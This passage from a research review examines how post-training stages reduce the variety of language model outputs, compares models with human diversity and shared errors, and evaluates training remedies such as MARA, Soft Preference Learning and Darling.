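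Think writes out its reasoning before answering, which might itself have narrowed its answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip the reasoning, and they report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their per-task figures are mostly consistent with that finding, but the final model's embedding distance roughly doubled on the three summarisation sets. The summaries also got much worse, so the extra variety may have come from bad summaries. On one set of news articles, a judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 50% of the time, down from 98%. On mathematics and programming, skipping the reasoning lowered accuracy without adding variety.

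RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless without SFT and DPO, because a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety, and most of these models had improved very little. On school mathematics problems, they were right on 50% to 61% of first tries, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, compared with 97% for Think and Instruct.

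A coding version trained for longer raised its first-try score on a set of programming problems from 1.6% to 66.5%, while the overall variety of its programs stayed close to the base model's. Among correct programs, embedding distance was lower than in the base model (0.071 against 0.123), but structural variety was almost as high (0.576 against 0.590). However, the base model wrote few correct programs to compare with.

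### Whether the lost answers were worth keeping

Losing diversity would be harmless if the missing answers were all wrong or useless. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks with checkable answers by calculating the embedding distance over all 16 answers to a prompt, and then over only the correct ones. On school mathematics, the distance over all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop 70% as large.

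The share varied greatly between tasks, from under a tenth on one programming test to 83% on precise instructions. Karouzos and colleagues put it at 57% to 64% for mathematics and 38% for a second programming test. The distances they publish for the final Think model give higher shares, about 70% for mathematics and 65% for that programming test. By either set of figures, removing errors explains only part of the loss. The comparison is imperfect because it covers only problems that a model solved at least twice, so the base model's average comes from fewer, and probably easier, problems.

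They also compared Think without its reasoning to an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics. Both got about 49% of algebra problems right, but the RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as far apart as Think's. A majority vote over 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. Since the two models were equally accurate, the number of wrong answers cannot explain this gap.

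Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that the useful measure is how many different good answers a user gets in a given number of tries. They took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the goal, leaving only a description of the input, so that a model could write any program that took that input. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs as the same if they gave identical outputs.

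Preference-trained models often scored lower for diversity than base and SFT models on measures that ignore quality. They scored higher on Shypula and colleagues' measure, which accounts for quality, even though their valid programs were more alike. This can happen when preference-trained models write more valid programs. Suppose a base model writes 20 valid programs in 100 tries, all distinct, and a preference-trained model writes 80, of which 50 are distinct. The second model repeats itself more but gives the user 30 more distinct programs.

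This is good evidence that preference training can help someone with a fixed number of tries. It is weaker evidence about ideas, because a pointless program counts as valid if it runs. One version of the measure can also raise a model's score for failing, because it counts a valid and an invalid program as different. A model that wrote the same working program half the time and a broken one otherwise would score about 0.5, while a model that always wrote the working program would score zero.

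### Several views in one answer

Variety between answers can also fall because each answer contains more. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended requests. On the controversial questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, but the average length of an answer also rose, from 37 words to 412.

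Base answers usually said yes or no, while most chat answers presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. They also asked GPT-4 whether a chat answer covered the content of each of five base answers to the open-ended requests. The base answers with the most uncovered content tended to be unhelpful, so the researchers found little sign that the chat answers had lost useful information.

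A separate experiment suggests that the chat model's answers were already within the base model's range. Lake and colleagues prompted the base model with a few example exchanges and a summary of the chat model's answer. On the open-ended requests, the closest of five base answers overlapped with the chat answer almost as much as two chat answers overlapped with each other (0.33 against 0.34). This fits the theory that preference training reweights answers the model could already give, although the summaries already contained much of the chat answers' content.

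This is a convincing reply to the worry about lost views on two-sided questions, but it doesn't extend to stories, since a writer who wants ten different plots gains nothing from one longer story. Even on contested questions, an answer that gives both sides may not tell the reader how many people hold each view. GPT-4 is also a questionable judge of what was worth keeping, because it went through preference training itself and may undervalue the unusual answers that such training removes. Lake and colleagues add that their method cannot detect views missing from the base model.

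### Too little variety and too much

All these comparisons use the base model's variety as the standard, but that may not be the right amount. Skobelev and colleagues instead compare models with people. They measure the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match (one minus heterozygosity), and divide the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 1 means equal variety, 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and below 1 means the model is more varied than people.

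SFT on a limited sample can leave a model with too little variety or too much. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and two models trained on different small samples learn splits of 70–30 and 30–70. The two models average to the correct split, but each has a collision probability (the chance that two sampled answers match) of 0.58 instead of 0.5. This is drift, because random sampling has reduced variety without favouring either answer overall. Now suppose people split 90–10, and a model that started at 50–50 has only reached 70–30. Its collision probability is 0.58, compared with 0.82 for people, so it is too varied.

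Both errors should shrink with more data. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. SFT reduces an estimate of that divergence, so a model that learns the human distribution closely must also learn its variety.

They tested this on answers to three large opinion surveys, using four small instruction-trained models. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began close to the human level, but fine-tuning on a small number of examples raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. On programming problems, two models began too uniform and two too varied, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four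 towards the human level.

This helps explain the Olmo 3 results. SFT tends to reproduce the variety of its examples, so a model that imitates two teachers should become about as narrow as they are. If so, Think lost variety because SFT worked as intended on narrow data. However, the surveys are an easier case than long free-form answers because the model only chooses from a short list. Matching variety also doesn't guarantee matching opinions. If 90% of people choose one of two answers and a model chooses the other 90% of the time, the collision probabilities are equal.

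### Training on problems already solved

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), without a KL penalty. Between epochs 5 and 20, the average share of problems solved in a single try (pass@1) on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

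Chen and colleagues attribute this to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. The model tries each problem eight times per epoch. If its true success rate is one in eight, its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 100%. More training on that problem cannot improve pass@256, but it still makes the favoured solutions more common and the others rarer. This matches the theory of expected return, which predicts that variety should keep falling with longer training, even among equally rewarded answers.

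However, one success in eight tries is weak evidence that a model's success rate is one in eight. A model that solves a problem only 0.5% of the time still has about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, and its pass@256 is only about 72%. The method Chen and colleagues propose allows for this uncertainty when estimating how much each problem can still add to pass@k, and it skips problems that can add almost nothing. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the method kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, while standard reinforcement learning reduced it to 68.7%. Its single-try accuracy (pass@1) was lower than GRPO's, at 37.1% compared with 39.6%.

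They also trained a model only on problems that it had failed eight times out of eight. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets, whereas training only on problems with more successes could lower it. This supports their account, but the experiment changed both the choice of problems and the kind of feedback the model received. When all eight answers are wrong, there is no correct answer to reinforce, so training only makes the wrong answers less likely. Part of the benefit may come from that. Their baseline with a reduced weight on correct answers also lost less pass@256 than standard training on the harder sets, which is consistent with this explanation.

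As an indirect measure of variety, pass@256 would also miss the loss of a second or third way of solving a problem.

### Separating the causes

Kirk and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of a single method. Their summarisation models share a base model, an SFT stage and a task, so the difference between the SFT and RLHF models comes from the RLHF stage. Their comparison does not separate the effects of raters' preferences, reward model errors and the training process itself, and they used only one value of β.

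In the Olmo 3 comparison, the share of the loss assigned to each stage also depends on the order of the stages. A later stage can only remove variety that earlier ones have left, so DPO's 4% share in Think is weak evidence of what DPO would do to a base model. A cleaner experiment would train two SFT models from the same base model, one on each SFT dataset, and then train each of them separately on each DPO dataset. Comparing the four resulting models would show whether the SFT data, the DPO data or a particular combination mattered most.

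Such an experiment would need repeated runs, because training can settle on different answers by chance, as GX-Chen and colleagues saw when they rewarded two numbers equally. It would also need several model sizes. The main results here come from models with 7 billion weights or fewer, apart from some of Shypula and colleagues' comparisons, and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that larger models lose more variety. To learn whether skipping SFT and DPO preserves variety, researchers would have to train RL-Zero models until they were as accurate as Think or Instruct, then compare the diversity of their correct answers.

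## Surveys of released models: repetition within a model and likeness between models

Most of the controlled experiments used small models whose developers had published their training methods. Surveys also cover the larger, often closed models that many people use as assistants. They measure how much a single model repeats itself and how similar different models' answers are.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

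*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on requests from real users. The researchers took WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o to pick out about 26,000 queries with many possible good answers, such as requests for a joke or a slogan. Each model answered 100 of these queries 50 times each at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers compared the answers by embedding similarity, which is one minus the usual embedding distance.

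The 25 models that Jiang and colleagues report in detail repeated themselves heavily. The average similarity between a model's 50 answers to a query was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities ranging from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs. The average similarity between DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, was 0.81.

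In another test, the researchers pooled all 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each query and picked the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would have come from a single model.

Some repetition was reasonable, because not every query was equally open. Three people reviewed each of 100 queries, and for 89 of them, at least two reviewers judged the query open-ended. But in nearly a fifth of the individual ratings, the reviewer thought there were fewer than three reasonable answers. The sampling settings also removed some variety, because at each step the software drew only from the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2.0 with min-p sampling, which discards words much less likely than the most likely one. Even then, 61% of pairs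 had a similarity above 0.8.

They also collected 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of answers, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models, and language models acting as judges, agreed less with people's average ratings when the answers were of similar quality. Scoring errors could be especially harmful in these cases, because when the KL penalty is weak, even a small difference in reward makes the trained model almost always give the higher-scoring answer. However, correlations usually fall when quality varies less, even if the scorer is just as accurate, so the drop in agreement may overstate how much worse the scorers are at judging similar answers.

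### How similar different ideas look

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how varied answers would score. For reference, Jiang and colleagues randomly paired answers to different queries, and these pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this reference is far too low, because two answers to the same query share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the reference is not a matched baseline.

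Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how similar answers to the same query are when they express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". They used answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. To tell the ideas apart, they had the language model Claude Fable 5 label answers to 15 queries, and they separately grouped answers to 50 queries by their embeddings.

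| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries | about 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas (embedding groups) | 0.72 | 32% |

Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same question. But an excess remains. Under min-p sampling, 61% of pairs were above 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the share among pairs with different ideas. That ratio is approximate because Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of pairs in their text, but the chart's caption refers to average similarity per query.

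The evidence for likeness between models is weaker. The lowest average similarity between two models is 0.71, about the level that different ideas produce, so the least similar pairs may often be giving different ideas. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. If the models were completely distinct, the expected count would be one. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 different human writers.

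### Metaphors for time

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the effect with the request "Write a metaphor about time". They originally wrote in the caption that the answers "form just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In the current version, they describe two visually prominent regions instead. The change matters because the plot reduces each embedding to two dimensions. Two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation when Schaeffer and colleagues made similar plots for 12 topics.

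They also had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver (some answers offered several metaphors). In the original models' answers, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% a weaver, so the weaver cluster was tiny and the answers were even more concentrated than the original description suggests. Among the 617 new answers that committed to one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86.

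Time was an extreme example, however, because individual models repeated themselves more on it than on any of the other 11 topics. Across all 12 topics, the effective number of ideas per topic was about 3.3, though the labeller could not classify a fifth of the answers.

The finding that individual models repeat themselves holds up well. In Schaeffer and colleagues' newer set of models, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, close to the original result. The claim that the time metaphors fall into two clusters does not hold up, and neither does the conclusion that developers must fix the problem in training. Jiang and colleagues based that conclusion partly on the failure of min-p sampling, and the current version of their paper softens it. But the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence that others would fail, and rewording the prompt did raise embedding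 diversity, although it did not clearly add ideas.

A matched human baseline would show how much of the repetition is excessive. The river is an old metaphor for time, so models that favour it may be reflecting human writing. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 85.1% of the answers with one metaphor used the river, so two such answers would both use it about 72% of the time. If 85% of people also chose the river, the models would be about as varied as people on this question. If only 30% did, two people would both choose it 9% of the time, and the models would be far too narrow.

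To find out, researchers would need many people to answer the same queries at a similar length, and would have to label both sets of answers in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts, but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Comparisons with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with people on 390 prompts in 13 languages. The human answers came from an existing collection in which volunteers had responded to the same prompts. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

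The fairest comparison, between different models and different people, gives a gap of 0.093. The larger gap of 0.200 comes from comparing 50 answers from one model with single answers from about three people. That comparison still matters to users, because many people consult the same assistant but hear from many different humans.

People's answers were also less similar to one another than model answers with different ideas, for which Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of 0.70. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the prompts differed, but the gap suggests that a common style may make models' answers look similar even when their ideas differ.

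Length may also contribute, since the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and people's averaged 585. Cutting every answer to its first 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model and people, but Davey and colleagues did not repeat this check for different models.

Basque was the only language in which different people's answers were more alike than different models' answers. The gap between one model's repetition and people's was larger in languages the model translated into well. This is partly because small models write incoherent text in unfamiliar languages, which an embedding network scores as diverse. But the association remained when Davey and colleagues excluded cases in which a model often answered in the wrong language.

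Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, avoided most of the length problem by using creativity tests with short answers. They compared 102 people with seven models from different developers. In one test, the Alternative Uses Task, participants list creative uses for a household object such as a fork. The table gives the average embedding distance between participants, so higher numbers mean more variety.

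| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Alternative uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Chain of up to 20 word associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Restricting the alternative uses to single words halved the gap in variety between models and people, so a good part of the gap was due to the form of the answers. The ten-word test is the best-controlled comparison because it fixes both the number and the length of the answers, and the models were still clearly less varied. Yet on that test, individual models scored slightly higher for originality than individual people. A user could therefore get an answer that seems original without knowing that other people's assistants have given much the same one.

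Wenger and Kenett also compared five Llama models on the alternative uses test. The average distance was 0.441 between these models and 0.445 between unrelated models, so switching to another developer's model added almost no variety.

Asking models to imitate different people does not make their output as diverse as that of real people either. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that collections of metaphors from simulated participants were always less diverse than those from real participants, even when the real participants had used AI for ideas. Raising the temperature helped only up to a point.

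### Variety beyond wording

Two groups can have the same overall spread of answers for different reasons. In one, every person might waver between red and blue. In the other, half the people might always say red and half always blue. Only the second contains people with different views. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried to separate these cases by comparing variation within simulated individuals with variation across them.

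*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025) describes two tests. In one, people chose which of 88 colours they most associated with a word, and did so twice for each word. In the other, people judged which concepts were more alike, for example whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and a statistical model estimated how many different versions of a concept the group held. The researchers gave ten open models the same tests and simulated different individuals by changing the temperature or the prompt.

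No model matched people's diversity on the colour test, and only a few models without preference training matched it on the concept test. Most preference-trained versions were no more diverse than their counterparts, though some of Google's Gemma models were exceptions. Adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to the prompt increased diversity more than adding descriptions of different people did. This suggests that some of the added variety was noise rather than a better imitation of human differences.

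In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), emotion ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 between two models and 0.47 between a model and people. The models therefore seem to differ from people in similar ways.

*NoveltyBench* (2025) counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives in ten tries at an everyday request. The benchmark contains 100 handpicked prompts and 1,000 from WildChat, according to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025). *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the benchmark's developers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers and trained a classifier to group equivalent answers. Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would still benefit from seeing the other, so rewording alone should not raise the score.

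The score counts types but ignores how evenly the answers are spread among them. Ten answers split 8–1–1 and ten split 4–3–3 both score 3, although their effective numbers of types are 1.9 and 3.0. The classifier also makes mistakes. Given one pair of equivalent answers and one pair of different answers, it ranks the two pairs correctly about 81% of the time, according to the figure that Schaeffer and colleagues cite.

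### Default answers and requested perspectives

Most of these surveys measure a model's default answers, the ones it gives when the prompt does not ask for a particular perspective. A narrow default matters less if users can get other perspectives on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) examines whether training that narrows the default also makes a model less able to give a requested perspective, an ability the paper calls steerability.

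One study used SFT to train GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the training favoured one side. Well before the end of the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly every new question.

With more training, the models also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly asked for it. This happened even on questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of the training data. The decline came later when the models answered in their own words, so some could still argue for a view after they had stopped selecting it in multiple-choice questions. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the decline worse.

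A model might fail to answer from a requested perspective because it refuses or because it cannot tell which answer fits. To separate these explanations, Dierking and colleagues described a perspective and asked models which of two answers expressed it. The models usually failed this test on the same questions where they could not be steered, and outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

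A short round of SFT on such recognition questions raised both recognition and steerability in Llama 3.1 from near zero to above 90%, while the trained default mostly remained. The fast recovery suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may have carried over from one kind of prompt to the other.

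The training was also much more one-sided than real assistant training. The correct answer was always on the same side, and the training questions included no requests for the opposite perspective, so a model could learn to ignore such requests. Dierking and colleagues say their experiment is not meant to describe deployed models. To measure the problem in released models, surveys would have to include each question both in a neutral form and with a request for a particular perspective.

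### Shared mistakes

When a question has one right answer, all models that get it right agree, so shared mistakes are better evidence that models are alike. Two independent models would often choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

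Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where known, architecture. Better models from different companies may therefore protect against each other's errors less than one would expect.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Errors in the answer key could also inflate agreement among accurate models, which would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it estimates how tempting each wrong answer is from the other models' errors, and measures only the agreement beyond what this would predict. This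 helps find unusually similar pairs, but it also removes agreement on any mistake that nearly all models share because of similar training.

Shared mistakes can affect who gets a job interview. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have been rejected everywhere. Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, but the result shows that getting a second opinion from another model may help little.

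Later studies found the same pattern in newer models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. All 15 were wrong on 16 of the 480 mixed questions (3.3%), whereas a standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted 0.11%. On the harder set, all were wrong on 6 of 200 questions. A few faulty answer keys could substantially change such small counts, but the results suggest that average correlations understate the risk that every model gets the same question wrong.

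*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones was only 0.07. A developer who wants a panel of independent judges may therefore gain more by adding a less accurate open-weight model than another leading one. However, the most independent panel did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

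A high correlation is less informative in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But even independent forecasters can have highly correlated errors on unpredictable events, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who predicted otherwise is wrong in the same direction. The models therefore need to be compared with people who answered the same questions.

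### Possible causes of the likeness

If two herds of cattle look alike, a breeder can check their pedigrees to see whether the herds share ancestors or their owners selected for the same traits. Developers of language models rarely publish equivalent records. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may resemble each other because their developers use similar data or train on other models' output, but they could not test this because most training details are secret. Kim and colleagues found one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no published connection between the two models.

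Similar pretraining text and similar rater preferences could also make models alike without copying. A survey of finished models cannot separate these explanations, because all of them predict similar answers. Researchers can better separate them by studying open models, whose training they can inspect or repeat.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which concerned their five test topics. The resulting model already favoured one comparison for four of the five, including a river for time. The researchers then did separate training runs with one extra metaphor per topic. When the extra metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%. When the extra metaphor was implausible, such as one comparing time to a sandwich,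 the model did not adopt it, and 48% of its time metaphors still used a river.

They conclude that the likeness comes from pretraining, and that SFT can reveal or amplify it but not introduce it. This could explain why models from different companies give the same answers most often, since their pretraining collections probably overlap. It may also help explain why the Olmo 3 base model gave such varied answers before SFT. A base model's answers may vary partly because it assigns probability to many kinds of text, and a tendency towards particular metaphors may only show once it reliably writes metaphors.

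But SFT can introduce favourites. Fortier and colleagues found that the model learned the implausible time metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Real SFT collections can contain millions of examples, often from a few teacher models, so a teacher's favourite idea could easily appear more than seven times.

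## Trials of remedies: changed objectives, data and prompts

Developers can try to preserve variety by changing the training objective, the answers they reward, the training data or the prompt. Researchers have tested all four without borrowing anything from animal breeding, so a method inspired by breeding is worth adopting only if it adds to what these achieve.

### Changing the objective

With the usual KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as the reference model and turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the rewards so that the optimal policy under the same objective spreads probability more evenly across good answers. At each training step, the algorithm samples a batch of answers and counts those above a reward threshold as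 good. The good answer with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor. Every other good answer gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus of β, the weight on the KL penalty, times the logarithm of the ratio between the anchor's probability and its own under the reference model. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 90% and 10%, both earn a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. The rarer answer's bonus is 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22. This exactly offsets the common answer's higher starting probability, so the optimum gives each answer 50%.

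GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on their task of outputting 1 or 2, where many runs now produced a nearly even mix instead of settling on one number. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests, with a reward model scoring the answers. On a separate set of creative requests, the model gave an average of 4.01 meaningfully different answers per prompt before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 4.62 after the better version of MARA. A second reward model, not used in training, also scored MARA's answers higher than GRPO's.

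The evidence from the creative task is modest. Standard training had hardly reduced the number of different answers, so there was little lost diversity to restore, and MARA's advantage over GRPO was less than two standard errors. Mean embedding distance fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under both methods.

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts. One part rewards high entropy in the model, and the other discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Standard training gives both parts the weight β, while their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy part its own weight, α. It can train on the same preference pairs as DPO, with α multiplying the new model's log-probabilities and β multiplying the reference model's.

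If α is twice β, the optimal odds between any two answers are the square root of their odds under DPO, so 100 to 1 becomes 10 to 1. This works like a sampling temperature applied to whole answers. Unlike word-by-word temperature, it never changes which of two answers is more likely.

Slocum and colleagues compared the method with DPO by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public preference dataset. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but filled some of them with non-words. Soft Preference Learning with α at twice β added a similar amount of variety with much less damage.

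Quality still fell at high values of α, and the best settings were well below α = 1, the value at which the model would match the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues suggest that random errors in the ratings are one reason. Another possible reason, based on their formula, is that raising α also weakens the reference model's influence. If β is 0.1 and α is 1, an answer that was ten billion times less likely than another under the reference model counts as only ten times less likely, so the model could produce a lot of nonsense.

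Sinha and colleagues try to remove the feedback loop in which common answers get more reinforcement because the model tries them more often. Their method, inverse probability scaling, samples a group of answers, sorts them by outcome and divides each answer's reward by its outcome's share of the group. If six of eight answers reach outcome A, two reach outcome B and all are correct, each A answer gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B answer gets 1/0.25, or 4. A lower limit on the share keeps very rare outcomes from receiving very large rewards. Training then continues with ordinary GRPO. Without a KL penalty, training reaches equilibrium when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

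They tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, and measured what share of the valid solutions the trained model found. The share rose from 16% under GRPO to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical rules.

These are large gains, but HypoSpace is an easy case because each puzzle has a finite list of checkable solutions. The 44% result was also the best of 15 combinations of group size and lower limit tested on that task. With groups of four, the method found only 17.6%. In free-form writing, almost every essay is unique, so each would make up the same share of its group, and the method would change nothing unless the essays were first sorted by idea.

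The table compares the optimum under each objective for two answers. The common answer starts at 90% and scores 1, and the rarer answer starts at 10%. β is 0.1, α is 0.2, and the threshold for MARA is 0.8.

| Objective | Rarer answer's final share if it scores 0.9 | Rarer answer's final share if it scores 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KL penalty | 3.9% | 0.004% |
| Soft Preference Learning | 16.8% | 0.6% |
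| MARA | 50% | 0.004% |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 47.4% | 16.7% |

MARA and inverse probability scaling both preserve the good alternative, but inverse probability scaling also makes the poor answer more common than it was before training. It is therefore better suited to checkers that score wrong answers as zero than to reward models that give poor answers partial credit.

### Changing which answers earn rewards

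Developers can also keep a standard training algorithm and change which answers it favours. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, do this by choosing different pairs for DPO:

1. Sample a pool of answers to a prompt and score each one with a reward model.
2. Put the answers near the top of the reward range in one group and those near the bottom in another.
3. Choose the most unusual answer in the top group as the preferred one, and the most typical answer in the bottom group as the rejected one.
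4. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO formula.

An answer can count as unusual if it has a low probability under the model, if it uses rare words, or if another language model picks it as the most different.

In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original model named more than 10% of its people Astrid. Averaged over the three attributes, the best version of the new method produced 30% more diversity than the original model and 45.6% more than ordinary DPO. They also report a 74.6% increase in story diversity, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

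The test with invented people used the same single prompt for training and evaluation. The results therefore show only that the method can vary the answers to a known request, not that the variety carries over to new requests. All correctly formatted answers earned the same reward, so the top and bottom groups were identical, and training made common names less likely though nothing was wrong with them. This is harmless when the people are invented, but it would be a mistake to make correct answers to factual questions less likely just because they are common.

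In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build diversity into the reward for reinforcement learning. Their method, Darling, samples eight answers to a prompt and uses a trained classifier to judge which ones mean the same thing. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning. Darling multiplies this score by the answer's quality score and trains the model on the result with a slightly modified GRPO.

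Suppose six of the eight answers tell the same joke, with a quality score of 0.9, and another answer tells a unique joke with a score of 0.6. Each repeated joke differs from two of the other seven answers, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/7, or about 0.26. The unique joke differs from all seven, so its reward is 0.6. Training therefore favours the weaker joke until the better one becomes less common.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user requests and compared Darling with other methods. The table shows the number of meaningfully different answers on NoveltyBench and a length-adjusted win rate on general requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

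| Training | Different answers, 8B model | Win rate, 8B model | Different answers, 70B model | Win rate, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely answers | 3.53 | 45.6% | 3.15 | 69.5% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 4.34 | 43.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

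Darling was the only method that improved on the original model's diversity at both model sizes, and it had the highest win rates. Among these trials, this comparison is the best evidence that increasing diversity need not reduce quality, because it covers several remedies on the same models and requests. Diverse Preference Optimization reduced the original model's diversity, but much less than GRPO did.

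However, the diversity scores may be too favourable to Darling. Li and colleagues trained the classifier that supplied the reward on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's own classifier, so the model may have learned to score well with that kind of classifier. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the measured loss of variety was much larger with an independent judge than with the judge that had supplied the reward.

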